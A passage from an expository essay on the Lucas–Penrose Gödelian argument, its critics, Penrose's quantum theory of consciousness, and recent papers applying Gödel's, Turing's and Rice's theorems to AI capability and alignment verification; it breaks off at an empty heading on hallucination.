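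A program similar to Rogers's guessing machine shows one way. Penrose's *P-sentences*, which say that a particular computation never halts, have the same form as Goldbach's conjecture. The program accepts every P-sentence at first and withdraws one if the computation halts when run. By correcting its errors, it approaches a standard that no machine can meet, but it can never determine which of the remaining sentences it won't have to withdraw. Mathematicians are much better at this than the program, but correcting their errors does not show that they aren't machines.

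### Filtering out the errors

Penrose also tried to show that the robots' errors could be removed mechanically. He assumed that false starred statements arise by chance, so a vote among many copies of the robots would expose them. He also argued that only finitely many statements need to be considered. McDermott reconstructed the argument with human mathematicians in place of the robots.

Suppose we give the mathematicians questions about whether particular computations halt, up to some maximum length. They have 500 years to answer each question and another 500 to look for mistakes, and we assume no wrong answer survives. A program could simulate this procedure for every question up to that length and draw all the logical consequences of the answers. The length limit appears in the program only as a number, so raising it hardly lengthens the program. If the limit is high enough, one of the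 questions is whether this program halts when given its own code. By the usual reasoning about halting, the program can't settle that question correctly, so the mathematicians it simulates must have left it unanswered.

McDermott accepted this result and called it ingenious. The result shows that any reliable procedure of this kind leaves some question open, but Penrose needs a question that people can easily answer. To answer this one, we would have to know that the simulation never makes a mistake, and the simulation would have to include a whole community of mathematicians and much of their surroundings.

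Penrose replied that McDermott had not addressed his actual argument. He said that anyone who appeals to errors to escape the argument must explain what "conspiracy" stops every computational procedure from weeding them out of a finite set. No conspiracy is needed, because for any finite set of questions, some program contains a table of exactly the correct answers. The difficulty is knowing which table is correct, which we must know before we can apply Gödel's theorem to it.

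McDermott also rejected the move from "I am F" to "F is sound". If someone showed him a program and said it was him, he would expect it to make mistakes. In the dialogue that ends Penrose's discussion, a robot mathematician follows the argument and goes mad. McDermott thought the robot could have admitted that it was sometimes wrong. Penrose can answer that F contains only what an idealised mathematician could establish, so F is sound by definition. This is a fair reply, but the conclusion then applies only to the idealised mathematician, and an actual mathematician might still be a machine.

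### Knowing that one is sound

Chalmers was willing to grant that our reasoning is sound. He argued that the problem is the claim to know unassailably that it is sound, because that claim leads to a contradiction even for a mind that is not a machine. He credited the central argument to McCullough, who had adapted a result by the logician Martin Löb.

Let B(A) mean "I unassailably believe A". Here B applies to the code number of a sentence, as provability does in Gödel's proof. Chalmers considers a reasoner who knows at least as much arithmetic as PA and meets four conditions:

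1. If she can assert A, she can assert B(A).
2. She can assert that if B(A) and B(A → C), then B(C).
3. She can assert that if B(A), then B(B(A)).
4. She can assert ¬B(0 = 1).

The first three mean that she can report her beliefs, and that she knows she can draw simple conclusions and report what she believes. The fourth is a weak form of the claim that she knows she is sound. By Gödel's method, there is a sentence G that she can prove equivalent to "I do not believe G". In a slightly shortened version of Chalmers's derivation, she can then assert each of these lines:

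5. G ↔ ¬B(G), by the choice of G.
6. B(G) → B(¬B(G)), from 5, 1 and 2.
7. B(G) → B(B(G)), from 3.
8. B(G) → B(0 = 1), because by 6 and 7 she would hold contradictory beliefs, and anything follows from a contradiction.
9. ¬B(G), from 8 and 4.
10. G, from 5 and 9.
11. B(G), from 10 and 1.

Lines 9 and 11 contradict each other, and the derivation never assumes that a program could list her beliefs. If we read B as "F proves", the derivation becomes a proof of Gödel's second theorem, and the first three conditions are the usual ones for a provability formula.

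Löb's theorem, from 1955, is more general. If the first three conditions hold and she can assert "if I believe A, then A", then she can already assert A. To prove this, we take a sentence L equivalent to "if I believe L, then A". If she believes L, she also believes that she believes it, so she believes A, and by her principle A is true. She can follow this reasoning, so she can assert "if I believe L, then A", which is equivalent to L. She therefore believes L, and also believes that she believes it, so she can assert A.

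For example, if she can assert "if I unassailably believe Goldbach's conjecture, then it is true", she can prove Goldbach's conjecture. If she can also assert this about its negation, she can prove the negation too. So she can't consistently assert in advance that whatever she unassailably believes is true, even though each of these conditionals sounds modest.

Chalmers concluded that we may be sound but cannot know it unassailably, and that Penrose was wrong to blame the contradiction on the supposition that he is F. But the derivation doesn't force us to give up the fourth condition in particular. In epistemic arithmetic, a mind can know that it is sound, because limits on what it can say about its own beliefs prevent Gödel's method from producing G.

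### Restricting the argument to P-sentences

Penrose chose a limit of this kind. He described an imaginary mind that asserts every true P-sentence and nothing else. This mind can privately reflect that everything it asserts is true. Chalmers's sentence G causes it no trouble, because "I do not believe G" is not a P-sentence when no computation can search the mind's beliefs. For a machine, the corresponding sentence is a P-sentence. Penrose concluded that his argument works if "sound" means only that every P-sentence the system proves is true.

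Feferman had already complained that *Shadows of the Mind* used the word in more than one sense. Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, listed this among several technical errors:

- "Sound" sometimes means that a system proves only true P-sentences, which holds for every consistent system containing PA, and sometimes means that everything it proves is true.
- Penrose took the statement that a system is ω-consistent to be a P-sentence, but it has a more complex form.
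- He credited Rosser with Gödel's second theorem.
- He used G(F) as a name for the statement that F is consistent, and then presented "if F is consistent, then G(F)" as a result, although it is trivial on that reading.
- He wrote that adding G(F) to a consistent system F always gives a consistent system. The theory T, which is PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, is a counterexample, because it refutes its own Gödel sentence.
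- He credited Feferman with Turing's 1939 completeness theorem.

Feferman said these errors should give readers pause but did not by themselves undermine Penrose's case. He also found it extremely implausible that the mind works like a computer, but said Penrose's argument did not strengthen his view. Penrose accepted the corrections and changed later printings. He explained that he had wrongly thought Gödel's original sentence was equivalent to ω-consistency, and he regretted that Feferman had not criticised the chapter containing the new argument.

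The mistake about adding G(F) bears on Penrose's reply to Chalmers. In step 3, Penrose infers that F′ is sound because F is sound and the added axiom is true. This inference is correct if "sound" means that everything the system proves is true, but it can fail if "sound" covers only P-sentences. For example, if PA is consistent, then T proves only true P-sentences and G(T) is true, but T plus G(T) is inconsistent.

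F′ proves a P-sentence S whenever F proves "if I am F, then S". These conditionals are not P-sentences, so the restricted kind of soundness does not guarantee that they are true. Step 3 therefore needs a broader premise than the one in Penrose's reply.

Penrose could extend the premise to cover these conditionals. The extended premise need not lead to Chalmers's contradiction, since a mind that knew every true P-sentence, and knew of each machine that it was not that machine, could consistently satisfy it. But no machine could satisfy it, because a machine that did could follow Penrose's steps and prove that it was not the machine it is. A mechanist will therefore deny that people know they are sound in this sense, and Penrose would have to show that they do.

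### Truth and knowledge that apply to themselves

Stewart Shapiro reached a similar verdict in *Mechanism, Truth, and Penrose's New Argument* (2003). He argued that Penrose seems to place no restriction on which sentences truth and knowability apply to, and that if so, the premises are inconsistent. The usual restrictions either make the reasoning invalid or require assumptions that a mechanist can reject. Per Lindström had argued in *Penrose's New Argument* (2001) that the argument is inconclusive. In 2006 he observed that people widely agreed on this but were less clear about exactly why.

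The problem is the sentence "I am F". F has to contain everything I can establish, including conditionals that begin with "if I am F". So "I am F" is a claim about what I can know, and it applies to sentences that contain it. Epistemic arithmetic has no such sentence, which is why "I am some machine" can be consistent with its axioms even though Penrose seems to refute it.

*On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* left the 1994 argument to a second paper, which Koellner also published in 2018. It uses a system called DTK, in which truth and knowability can apply to sentences that mention truth and knowability. Such sentences can produce paradoxes, so DTK applies the usual principles about truth only to sentences classed as determinate. Penrose's argument fails in DTK, which neither proves nor refutes that the mind is a machine.

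This does not rule out a successful version of the argument in another system, since logicians have many theories of self-applicable truth and don't agree on which is correct. DTK is one way of handling the paradoxes, but it doesn't give the proof against mechanism that Gödel expected from their solution. Penrose has continued to defend his argument, including in a 2006 lecture for Gödel's centenary, published in 2011.

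Even in 1996, though, Penrose said that the new argument was not his real reason for rejecting mechanism. The original, simpler reasoning had persuaded him during a logic course at Cambridge in 1952–53. He accepted that an unknowable algorithm was logically possible but found it implausible, partly because of evolution. Our ancestors did not need to judge statements that go beyond set theory, so he couldn't see how natural selection would have given them an algorithm for doing so. He thought it had favoured a general capacity for understanding, which he took to be non-computational. But natural selection might equally have favoured a general capacity that is computational and sometimes makes mistakes. Gödel's theorem does not help us choose between these two accounts.

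## Does the argument show anything about consciousness or the abilities of AI systems?

Penrose's two books are about consciousness and physics as well as mathematics, and journalists now quote him mainly for the prediction that AI will never be conscious. Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, so several steps separate it from that prediction:

1. No formal system produces exactly the arithmetical sentences that an idealised mathematician could establish.
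2. Mathematical understanding is not computation.
3. No computer could simulate the physical processes in a mathematician's brain.
4. These processes involve quantum effects inside neurons.
5. No computer will ever be conscious.

The objections to Lucas and Penrose so far concern the claim about formal systems. Even if that claim were true, the claims about consciousness and the abilities of AI systems would each need a further premise.

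### From mathematics to physics

An idealised mind may surpass every machine simply because of how we describe it, so Penrose needs the advantage to come from something real mathematicians have. He thinks this is conscious understanding. In his 2019 talk *AI, Consciousness, Computation, and Physical Law*, he argued from examples in chess and mathematics that such understanding is essentially distinct from computation. He also holds that a conscious brain obeys physical laws. If both claims are true, and no computer can even simulate what the brain does, then some physical process must be non-computable.

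In *Between The Motion And The Act*, Maudlin (1995) asked how we could learn anything about physics from a theorem about arithmetic. The evidence for a physical theory ultimately consists of the positions of bodies, such as needles on instruments and ink on printouts. So Gödel's theorem could count against a physical theory only by showing that some body moves in a way the theory can't account for. Here the body would be a mathematician's, and the movements might be those of her fingers as she types answers to questions.

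Penrose sometimes seems to claim that a robot's lack of consciousness would show in what it says, writing that it "ought ultimately to reveal itself, after a sufficiently long interrogation". Maudlin replied that Gödel's theorem can't establish this. Penrose presumably couldn't understand a sentence that takes 100,000 years to pronounce, so there are only finitely many conversations he could have. A program could contain a table that lists what Penrose would say next at every point in every one of them. Nobody could build the table in practice, but the program is possible, and it would answer exactly as Penrose does without understanding anything.

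Penrose had considered a similar objection in his book. He answered that a computer might produce the right output by chance, though the odds against this are enormous. Maudlin found the answer puzzling, because a program with the right table gives the right answers every time. Penrose may have meant that nobody could fill in the table correctly without understanding mathematics. That is plausible, but it doesn't show whether the physics of the brain is computable.

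Penrose could retreat to a weaker claim, that a computer might match a mathematician's behaviour but couldn't simulate what happens in her brain. Maudlin agrees that this is possible in principle. He imagines a brain that checks every whole number to see whether it is the sum of four squares. No Turing machine can complete an infinite check, but one can still print the correct answer, "yes". However, Maudlin found no argument in the book for the weaker claim that didn't rely on the stronger one about behaviour.

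Maudlin thinks Penrose missed the gap because "computational" can describe either something that carries out a computation or something that a computer can simulate. The planets don't manipulate symbols or follow rules of inference, yet a computer can simulate their orbits. In the same way, mathematicians might not reason by following an algorithm, even though a computer could simulate every particle in their brains. Maudlin accepts that mathematical understanding is more than computation, but he denies that this has any consequences for physics.

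### A simulated Penrose

Maudlin illustrates the point with a program that simulates Penrose's brain particle by particle. The program converts a spoken question into simulated signals in the auditory nerve and lets the simulated brain respond. If the simulated voice says it is unassailably convinced that a certain Turing machine never halts, the program prints "does not halt".

This program has mathematical opinions, so one can apply Turing's halting argument to it. But to get a contradiction this way, Penrose would have to prove that those opinions are always correct. Like the brain simulation Chalmers described, the program has no mathematical axioms to inspect, and evidence from neuroscience would not be a proof.

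Enlarging Penrose's brain would not help him check the program that simulates it, because simulating the larger brain would take a new, longer program. The same problem arises if he uses pencil and paper or asks colleagues for help.

Penrose's second argument avoids these difficulties, but it still needs the disputed premise that mathematicians know they are sound.

### The quantum theory of consciousness

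In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several states, such as being in different places. When someone measures its position, they find it in only one place. Physicists call this change the collapse of the wave function, and they disagree about whether it is a real physical event.

Ordinary quantum mechanics doesn't give Penrose the non-computable process he needs. A computer can calculate the probability of each outcome as precisely as we like, though for something as complex as a brain this would take an impossibly long time. He therefore proposed a new theory, *objective reduction*, in which gravity causes collapse. A superposition lasts for a time of roughly

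τ ≈ ħ / E

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the superposed states. The larger this energy, the sooner the collapse. On one estimate, an isolated superposition on the scale of an atom would last about ten million years, while that of a one-kilogram object would collapse almost immediately.

The formula predicts when a collapse happens but not which state results. Penrose adds the premise that the resulting state is neither random nor something a computer could calculate. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff then proposed that these collapses happen in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. In their theory, *orchestrated objective reduction* (Orch OR), microtubules in the brain organise the collapses into moments of conscious awareness. Nautilus' *Roger Penrose on Why Consciousness Does Not Compute*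 describes Orch OR as extremely ambitious but unconvincing to critics, and notes that Penrose regards objective reduction as a theory physicists have yet to discover.

In *Is Quantum Mechanics Relevant To Understanding Consciousness?*, the vision scientist Stanley Klein (1995) doubts that neurons could use quantum effects in this way. He considers a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. To produce a specifically quantum effect, the two states would have to overlap again later and interfere with each other. But firing changes the neuron's chemistry far too much for that, so any such effect would have to occur before it fires. Even then, the brain is warm and its proteins are floppy, so the states would quickly become entangled with countless vibrations around them.

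Penrose also wanted quantum coherence to explain the unity of the mind, so it would have to extend across much of the brain. But he conceded that neurons fire classically, and Klein found no account of how quantum coherence could then cross the gaps between them. Klein also thought it was unnecessary, because ordinary signals can spread coherent activity across the brain in about ten milliseconds.

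Penrose offered separate evidence from experiments by the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet on the timing of awareness. He calculated that a conscious response to a stimulus should take about a second and a half, with half a second to become aware of the stimulus and another second to act on it. People respond much faster than that, and he took this as a sign of quantum processes. Klein replied that the half-second delay applies only to very faint stimuli, and that the extra second came from experiments on spontaneous movements. He estimated that Libet's results are compatible with a total of 300 to 400 milliseconds.

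Klein's objections are about biology, and later experiments could overturn them. But confirming quantum effects in microtubules would not show that thought is non-computable. Quantum computers already rely on quantum effects. They can be much faster for some problems, but an ordinary computer with enough time and memory could solve any problem they can.

Tossing coins also doesn't let a machine reliably answer a class of questions that no ordinary program can answer. Suppose a coin-tossing machine answers each yes-or-no question in the class correctly more than half the time. An ordinary program can then work through longer and longer series of tosses, adding up the probabilities of "yes" and "no", until one total passes one half, and that answer is always correct.

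Maudlin raises a related problem for the collapse theory in *Shadows of the Mind*, in which collapses occur at random times. If mathematicians' conclusions depended on the timing of collapses in their brains, they would disagree with one another at random. If their conclusions don't depend on it, a computable theory of collapse would predict them just as well.

So the argument depends on Penrose's premise that collapse follows a non-computable law, and it is hard to see how an experiment could test this directly. Any experiment records only finitely many outcomes, and for any finite list there is a program that prints it. The evidence would have to come from a well-tested theory with non-computable consequences. The idea of such a theory isn't absurd, because Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that some differential equations have non-computable solutions. *Consciousness in Artificial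 Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) discusses their result among possible reasons to doubt that digital systems can be conscious. But the argument would also need evidence that brains use such a law, and that doing so helps people reach correct conclusions in mathematics.

Popular accounts often leave out these further requirements. The newsletter article *Quantum Proof Your Soul Isn’t Code*, by Decisive Liberty, reports that the neuroscientist Mike Wiest stiffened microtubules in rats' brains and found that this made consciousness harder to switch off. The article combines this result with Gödel's theorem to argue that no amount of computing power will make a machine conscious. At most, the experiment suggests that microtubules affect how anaesthesia works. Microtubules support cells and help transport material inside them, so the effect need not be quantum, let alone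 non-computable.

### From physics to conscious AI

Chalmers separates three questions that Penrose's discussion runs together:

- What does it take to simulate our physical actions?
- What does it take to produce conscious awareness?
- What does it take to explain conscious awareness?

One can answer each question by saying that computation is enough, that physical features beyond computation are needed, or that even physics is not enough. Chalmers counts 27 combinations of answers. The Gödelian argument, if it worked, would bear on the question about simulation. One could accept that a computer can simulate everything a brain does and still deny that the simulation would be conscious, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet.

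Chalmers also argued that quantum processes explain consciousness no better than computation does. Penrose found it hard to see why carrying out a computation should produce an inner life, but Chalmers thought it just as hard to see why a quantum collapse in a microtubule should. Chalmers added that Penrose doesn't claim to have explained this.

Penrose links ability to consciousness by assuming that real understanding requires awareness. According to machine-generated notes on the website TubeGraph, he said in an interview that "intelligence requires consciousness" and suggested replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "artificial cleverness" for current systems. If intelligence does require consciousness, an unconscious computer is not intelligent, but it does not follow that computers are unconscious.

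Penrose could reach that conclusion from the claim about mathematics only by showing that everything conscious involves a non-computable process, and mathematical understanding gives little reason to believe this. Most people think a dog can feel pain although it can't follow a proof. Similarly, even if no computer could understand mathematics as people do, a computer might still have simpler experiences. Penrose does hold the broader view, and told an interviewer for the University of Oxford that what is involved in consciousness "is not to do with computation", but he can't derive that view from a theorem about arithmetic.

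Press reports tend to omit these steps. Windows Central's *Nobel laureate claims "AI will not be conscious"* adds in its headline that AI shouldn't be considered intelligent "until it develops its own ideas". This suggests that a program could eventually count as intelligent, but Penrose thinks no program could, however original. A French report presented the prediction as a consequence of Gödel's theorem and said the theorem reveals truths that no set of formal rules can prove. But any given truth can be proved in some formal system, if only one that includes it as an axiom.

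In *Gödel and the nature of the mind*, written for a general audience, the philosopher and logician Wesley Wrigley argues that it is a mistake to conclude from the incompleteness theorems that a computer couldn't implement a mind.

The Gödelian argument also appears in current academic work on whether AI systems could be conscious. Campero and colleagues classify 14 objections by level and degree. The level is where the supposed obstacle lies: in what a system can compute, the algorithm it uses, or its physical make-up. The degree is how much the objection claims. A degree 1 objection holds that consciousness depends on something besides computation, which digital systems might still have. A degree 2 objection holds that digital consciousness faces serious practical obstacles, and a degree 3 objection holds that it is impossible.

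Campero and colleagues put the argument of Lucas and Penrose first on their list of objections to digital consciousness, at level 1 and degree 3. This means that, if the argument worked, it would rule out digital consciousness because of what digital systems can't compute. The degree doesn't measure how good an objection is, and Campero and colleagues deliberately take no side. They point out that any objection at this level needs the premise that consciousness requires some problem-solving ability that digital systems lack. That premise is missing from Gödel's theorem and from most of the debate about Lucas.

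The quantum objection is last on the list, at level 3. It counts as degree 1 if quantum computation is a kind of digital computation, and otherwise probably as degree 3. Someone could therefore believe that consciousness depends on quantum processes without accepting anything Penrose says about Gödel, and might even expect a quantum computer to be conscious.

### What AI systems can do

Predictions about consciousness are hard to test because people disagree about what would count as evidence. It is easier to test what programs can do.

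Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, argues that the success of large language models counts against Penrose. He reads *The Emperor's New Mind* as claiming that AI could never work because no program could capture something about Gödel's theorem and self-reference. Hofstadter drew the opposite conclusion about AI in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, but many readers, including Aaronson, came away thinking that self-reference was the key to intelligence.

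According to Aaronson, AI systems now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge, and nobody had to build self-reference into them. They can discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem because they learned to discuss almost everything. He compares this with set theory, which can prove theorems about itself without a special axiom for the purpose. He leaves the question of consciousness open, and allows that even Penrose could be right about its connection with exotic physics.

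Whether Aaronson has refuted Penrose depends on what Penrose predicted. If Penrose meant that programs would never be good at mathematics or conversation, he was wrong. But he required only that the interrogation be "sufficiently long" and set no limit on its length, so whenever a system passes a test, he can say that a longer one would have exposed it. No actual test can refute this claim, so it gave no guidance about what AI systems would be able to do by 2026 or any other date.

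The philosopher Theodor Nenu expects that chatbots will soon be able to teach advanced mathematical logic, including Gödel's theorems, given the progress of mathematical AI systems such as the geometry solver AlphaGeometry. They would then pass what the philosopher Peter Millican calls the Tutoring Test, which requires a system to help people understand a difficult academic subject. Nenu argues that a system which did this well, even in long conversations with expert logicians, would genuinely understand the Gödelian phenomena. It would then be clear that the argument of Lucas and Penrose rests on a sleight of hand, even if we couldn't say exactly where it goes wrong.

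Aaronson's remark that current models discuss Gödel's theorem better than most people suggests that Nenu's expectation is reasonable, though it is much weaker evidence than a series of conversations with experts would be. Penrose would probably deny that passing the test shows understanding. TubeGraph records him comparing current AI to mathematics students who cleverly repeat what they have learned without necessarily understanding it. An expert can usually expose such a student by asking unfamiliar questions, which is presumably why Nenu asks for long conversations. If a system answered such questions well and Penrose still denied that it understood, he would be relying on a view about what understanding is, not on a limit set by Gödel's theorem.

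A defender of Lucas could correctly reply that the chatbot might explain the Gödel sentence of PA, but that if it corresponds to a consistent formal system, it could never produce the Gödel sentence of that system. But nobody has shown that the expert logician is any different.

The theorem also applies to systems that do new mathematics. Suppose a model publishes only theorems that Isabelle has checked in higher-order logic, with no axioms added. If that logic is consistent, the model will never publish the statement that the logic is consistent. Mathematicians who accept only such proofs have the same restriction. A model that also publishes unchecked arguments can reach results that this logic can't prove, but it may make mistakes. Turing pointed out that the theorems don't limit fallible machines in the same way. The restriction rarely matters in practice, because very few mathematical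 problems depend on the consistency of the system that mathematicians use.

Lucas's conclusion is about everything that an idealised mind could establish, so no finite set of results can confirm or refute it. Even if AI systems did better than people on every test and proved every theorem that people will ever publish, Lucas could still be right about idealised minds, because there might be a theorem that the systems could not prove and a mathematician with unlimited time eventually would.

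## Do current papers on the limits of AI make the same step?

Lucas could apply Gödel's theorem to minds only by assuming that people can tell which systems are consistent. Since 2024, researchers have published papers that apply the theorems of Gödel and Turing to AI systems, usually to argue that language models must make mistakes or that nobody can verify that an AI system is safe. Most of these papers don't claim that people escape the limits. But some treat an AI system as a formal system without checking that it meets the theorem's conditions. Others prove that no method works for every program and conclude that none works for the particular program they discuss.

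### Is a language model a formal system?

In *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, Buono (2026) argues that every consistent and sufficiently expressive "finite syntactic system" leaves at least one theorem about its own limits unproved. Such a system has finitely many symbols, starting expressions and rules for rewriting expressions. Buono applies the result to security software, legal systems, economic models and AI.

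He turns a language model into such a system by treating each token (a word or piece of a word) as a symbol and assuming that the model always picks the most likely next token. Each rule then adds one token to a specific text. The model can take in only a limited amount of text, so there are finitely many rules, and together they work like a lookup table.

Gödel's theorem requires a consistent system. Buono argues that the model is consistent within a single run because only one output is possible for a given prompt. But a program that prints "0 = 0" and then "0 ≠ 0" every time we run it also has only one possible output, and that output contradicts itself.

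Buono concedes that a model may contradict itself across different prompts, so he applies the theorem to each run separately. This makes the expressiveness condition harder to meet, because a single run produces a finite text, while even Robinson arithmetic has infinitely many theorems. He also grants that practical language models are probably not expressive enough, since they have no explicit access to their own rules.

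His definitions also have a problem. He claims that a program can decide what a finite syntactic system derives, because a program can list all the derivations. But as with PA, being able to list the theorems doesn't make them decidable. Any system whose theorems a program can decide is therefore either inconsistent or too weak for the theorem to apply.

Buono tries to solve the problem of expressiveness by combining the model with a proof checker such as Lean. If Lean's logic is consistent, the combined system is incomplete. But the system proves only what Lean accepts, so it would be just as incomplete if people wrote the proofs. Buono also warns that an attacker could exploit an unprovable statement to make the combined system produce incorrect results. Incompleteness doesn't imply this, because a checker that never receives a valid proof of a statement doesn't certify it.

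In places, Buono drops the conditions altogether. He says his theorem directly implies that any language model with finitely many parameters has some proposition it can't derive. This is true for a much simpler reason: some statements are too long for the model to print. He also concludes that no AI system can work out its own fundamental limits, and that if consciousness requires this ability, no finite system is fully conscious. But PA proves a theorem about its own limits, namely that if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove G(PA).

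Buono accepts that people have the same limit if their reasoning is a finite system of this kind, so he doesn't repeat Lucas's claim that people escape it. But he says that when an AI system describes its own limits, the description must have come from human developers or observers. This assumes that people can work out such limits for themselves, which his theorem would rule out if it applied to them.

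### Trusting a system that never errs

Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, handle the conditions more carefully by building them into three definitions:

- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- A system is *trusted* if people assume that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

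They prove that no system has all three properties. In the simplest version of the proof, A is a system that judges whether programs halt and always gives an answer. We write a program P that runs A to judge whether P halts. If A outputs "yes", P runs forever, and otherwise P stops.

1. If A answered "yes", P would run forever, and A would have made a false claim.
2. A is accurate, so it does not answer "yes".
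3. P therefore stops.
4. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can follow these steps and conclude that P halts.
5. A can't answer "no" either, because that would be false, so it has to answer "don't know".

The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes fail to answer. In these cases, the program checks a record of A's reasoning instead of running A.

This is close to Penrose's 1989 argument from the halting problem, which required A to be sound and the mathematician to know that it was. Panigrahy and Sharan make that knowledge an explicit assumption, which they call trust. They write that they don't aim to separate human reasoning from every AI system, and they present their result as more restricted than the claims of Lucas and Penrose.

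The restriction is important because the person in the proof has no special ability. Both she and A can prove that P halts *if* A is accurate. She drops that condition only because she trusts A. A second program with "A is accurate" as an axiom could also conclude that P halts. So the theorem separates a system from any person or other machine that trusts it.

The definition of human-level reasoning is also very demanding. A system lacks it if any human can solve even one problem that the system can't. Probably no individual person meets this standard, since nobody can solve every problem that someone else has solved.

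*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025), the earlier version, used "safe" where the published version has "accurate", and "artificial general intelligence" where it has "human-level reasoning". The main argument is the same, but the earlier wording makes it easy to misread the theorem as a result about dangerous AI. A system that gave correct instructions for building a bomb would count as safe under the paper's definition, because it made no false claims. Panigrahy and Sharan did warn that their definitions were strict and that real systems could rely on other notions of safety, a warning that the new terms make less necessary.

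Current language models make false claims, so the main theorem doesn't apply to them. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version that tolerates some error. In this version, a system may answer "halts" with some probability, as long as that probability is within 0.25 of the program's actual chance of halting. For any such system that always finishes, some program provably halts with probability at least 0.99, yet the system always abstains on it. Current models presumably don't stay within this error limit either, because it applies to every program.

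Another version uses a time limit instead of undecidability. For any limit T, there is a program that people who trust A can easily prove won't stop within T steps, but A has to answer "don't know" if it runs for slightly less than T steps. Panigrahy and Sharan note that these are all worst cases, and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

Bui (2025) is less clear about how he uses the Gödelian argument. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* argues that current neural networks can't lead to artificial general intelligence at any scale. Bui names the Gödelian argument among the ideas he draws on, but he also includes an appendix titled "Argument against the Gödelian argument". He credits the argument to Lucas, Penrose and Benacerraf, although Benacerraf was one of its critics.

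### Rice's theorem

Claims that nobody can verify an AI system usually rely on Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written. "Never outputs the word *attack*" is such a property, while "has fewer than 100 lines" is not. The theorem states that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

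To see why, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever outputs "attack". Given any program M and input x, we can write a program Q that runs M on x and outputs "attack" if and only if M halts. By applying the checker to Q, we could solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible. Similar constructions work for the other properties that Rice's theorem covers.

This doesn't stop us from proving things about particular programs. Here is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two whole numbers a and b:

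1. If b is 0, print a and stop.
2. Otherwise, replace a with b, and b with the remainder of a divided by b.
3. Return to step 1.

For example, starting with 48 and 18, the program goes through (18, 12), (12, 6) and (6, 0), and prints 6. It halts on every input because the remainder is always smaller than b, so b keeps shrinking until it reaches 0. By Rice's theorem, no general test can decide whether a program halts on every input, but the short argument above proves it for this program.

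Other short programs are much harder, such as the 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) correctly points out that Rice's theorem doesn't rule out deciding particular cases. For any one program, the right answer is either "yes" or "no", so a procedure that always gives that answer decides the case. Proving which answer is right can be hard, as the 215-state machine for ZF illustrates, but engineers can choose not to build programs whose behaviour they can't prove anything about.

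### Is alignment undecidable?

Alignment means making an AI system behave as people intend. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, use Rice's theorem to show that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given alignment requirement. They don't conclude that aligned AI is impossible. They argue that developers should guarantee alignment through a system's architecture, rather than try to impose it on an arbitrary model afterwards. This is consistent with the theorem, because developers would be choosing programs that come with a proof of alignment.

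They also propose that the system should always halt. This helps for a single input, because we can run the system to the end and inspect the result. But it doesn't make every such system easy to verify over infinitely many inputs. For example, a program could take a number n, run another program M for n steps, and output "attack" if M has halted by then and "hello" if it hasn't. This program always halts, but we can't know whether it ever outputs "attack" without knowing whether M halts.

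Language models halt in practice, because they do a fixed amount of computation for each token and developers limit the length of their answers. They also accept only finitely many inputs. If we could check mechanically whether an answer is acceptable, we could in principle verify a fixed model by trying every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4699 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. So Rice's theorem doesn't rule out verifying such a model this way, but the number of prompts makes it infeasible.

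Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, thinks that restricting systems to finite hardware doesn't solve the problem. He relies on a theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which implies that no program can list exactly the statements of elementary logic that are true in every finite structure. He treats each hardware configuration as a finite structure and concludes that no general method can certify safety for all of them. This is correct if the certificate must cover machines of every possible size. But running an AI system safely requires a certificate only for the machines that will run it, and he accepts that one can verify a single finite system.

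His main concern is systems that modify themselves. He proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next modification. From this he concludes that we can certify lasting safety only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute, and that such systems are no longer general.

However, some systems can change a great deal and still keep a guarantee. Suppose a system can rewrite all of its code except for a fixed component, which blocks any output that contains the word "attack". If we prove that this component works and that the system can't alter or bypass it, no later version will output the word. The rest of the system can still learn new skills and run any program.

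Gumbau Mezquita discusses protections of this kind and regards them as sacrifices, some of which restrict what the system can become. People usually call a system general if it can do a wide range of tasks, which doesn't require that it could become unsafe. If "general" instead means that the system could become any program at all, nobody can guarantee that it will stay safe, because some programs are unsafe. A harder problem is that nobody has a definition of harm as exact as "outputs the word *attack*". That is a serious obstacle to verifying alignment, but it has nothing to do with undecidability.

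He also assumes that a general AI system must contain PA because it has to handle whole numbers. But Gödel's theorem applies to systems that prove arithmetical statements, not to every system that does arithmetic. A pocket calculator can add and multiply without proving any general statement about numbers.

A shorter version of the argument appears in work on expert systems, programs that answer questions using explicit rules. Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, extract facts from language models and write them in the programming language Prolog so that human experts can check them. They argue that language models can compute only computable functions, so the undecidability and incompleteness theorems apply to them, and that the models in principle can't provide guarantees.

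But a proof checker also computes only computable functions, and it can guarantee that a particular proof is valid. The same limits apply to Prolog programs, including the ones Garrido-Merchán and Puente recommend. Garrido-Merchán and Puente also don't ask whether human experts can determine whether every program halts. If the experts can't, undecidability is no reason to prefer their judgement. The practical case for the method is that language models make mistakes and experts can find some of them, which doesn't depend on this argument. In the experiments, 99.2% of 250 checked facts were correct.

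### Is hallucination inevitable?

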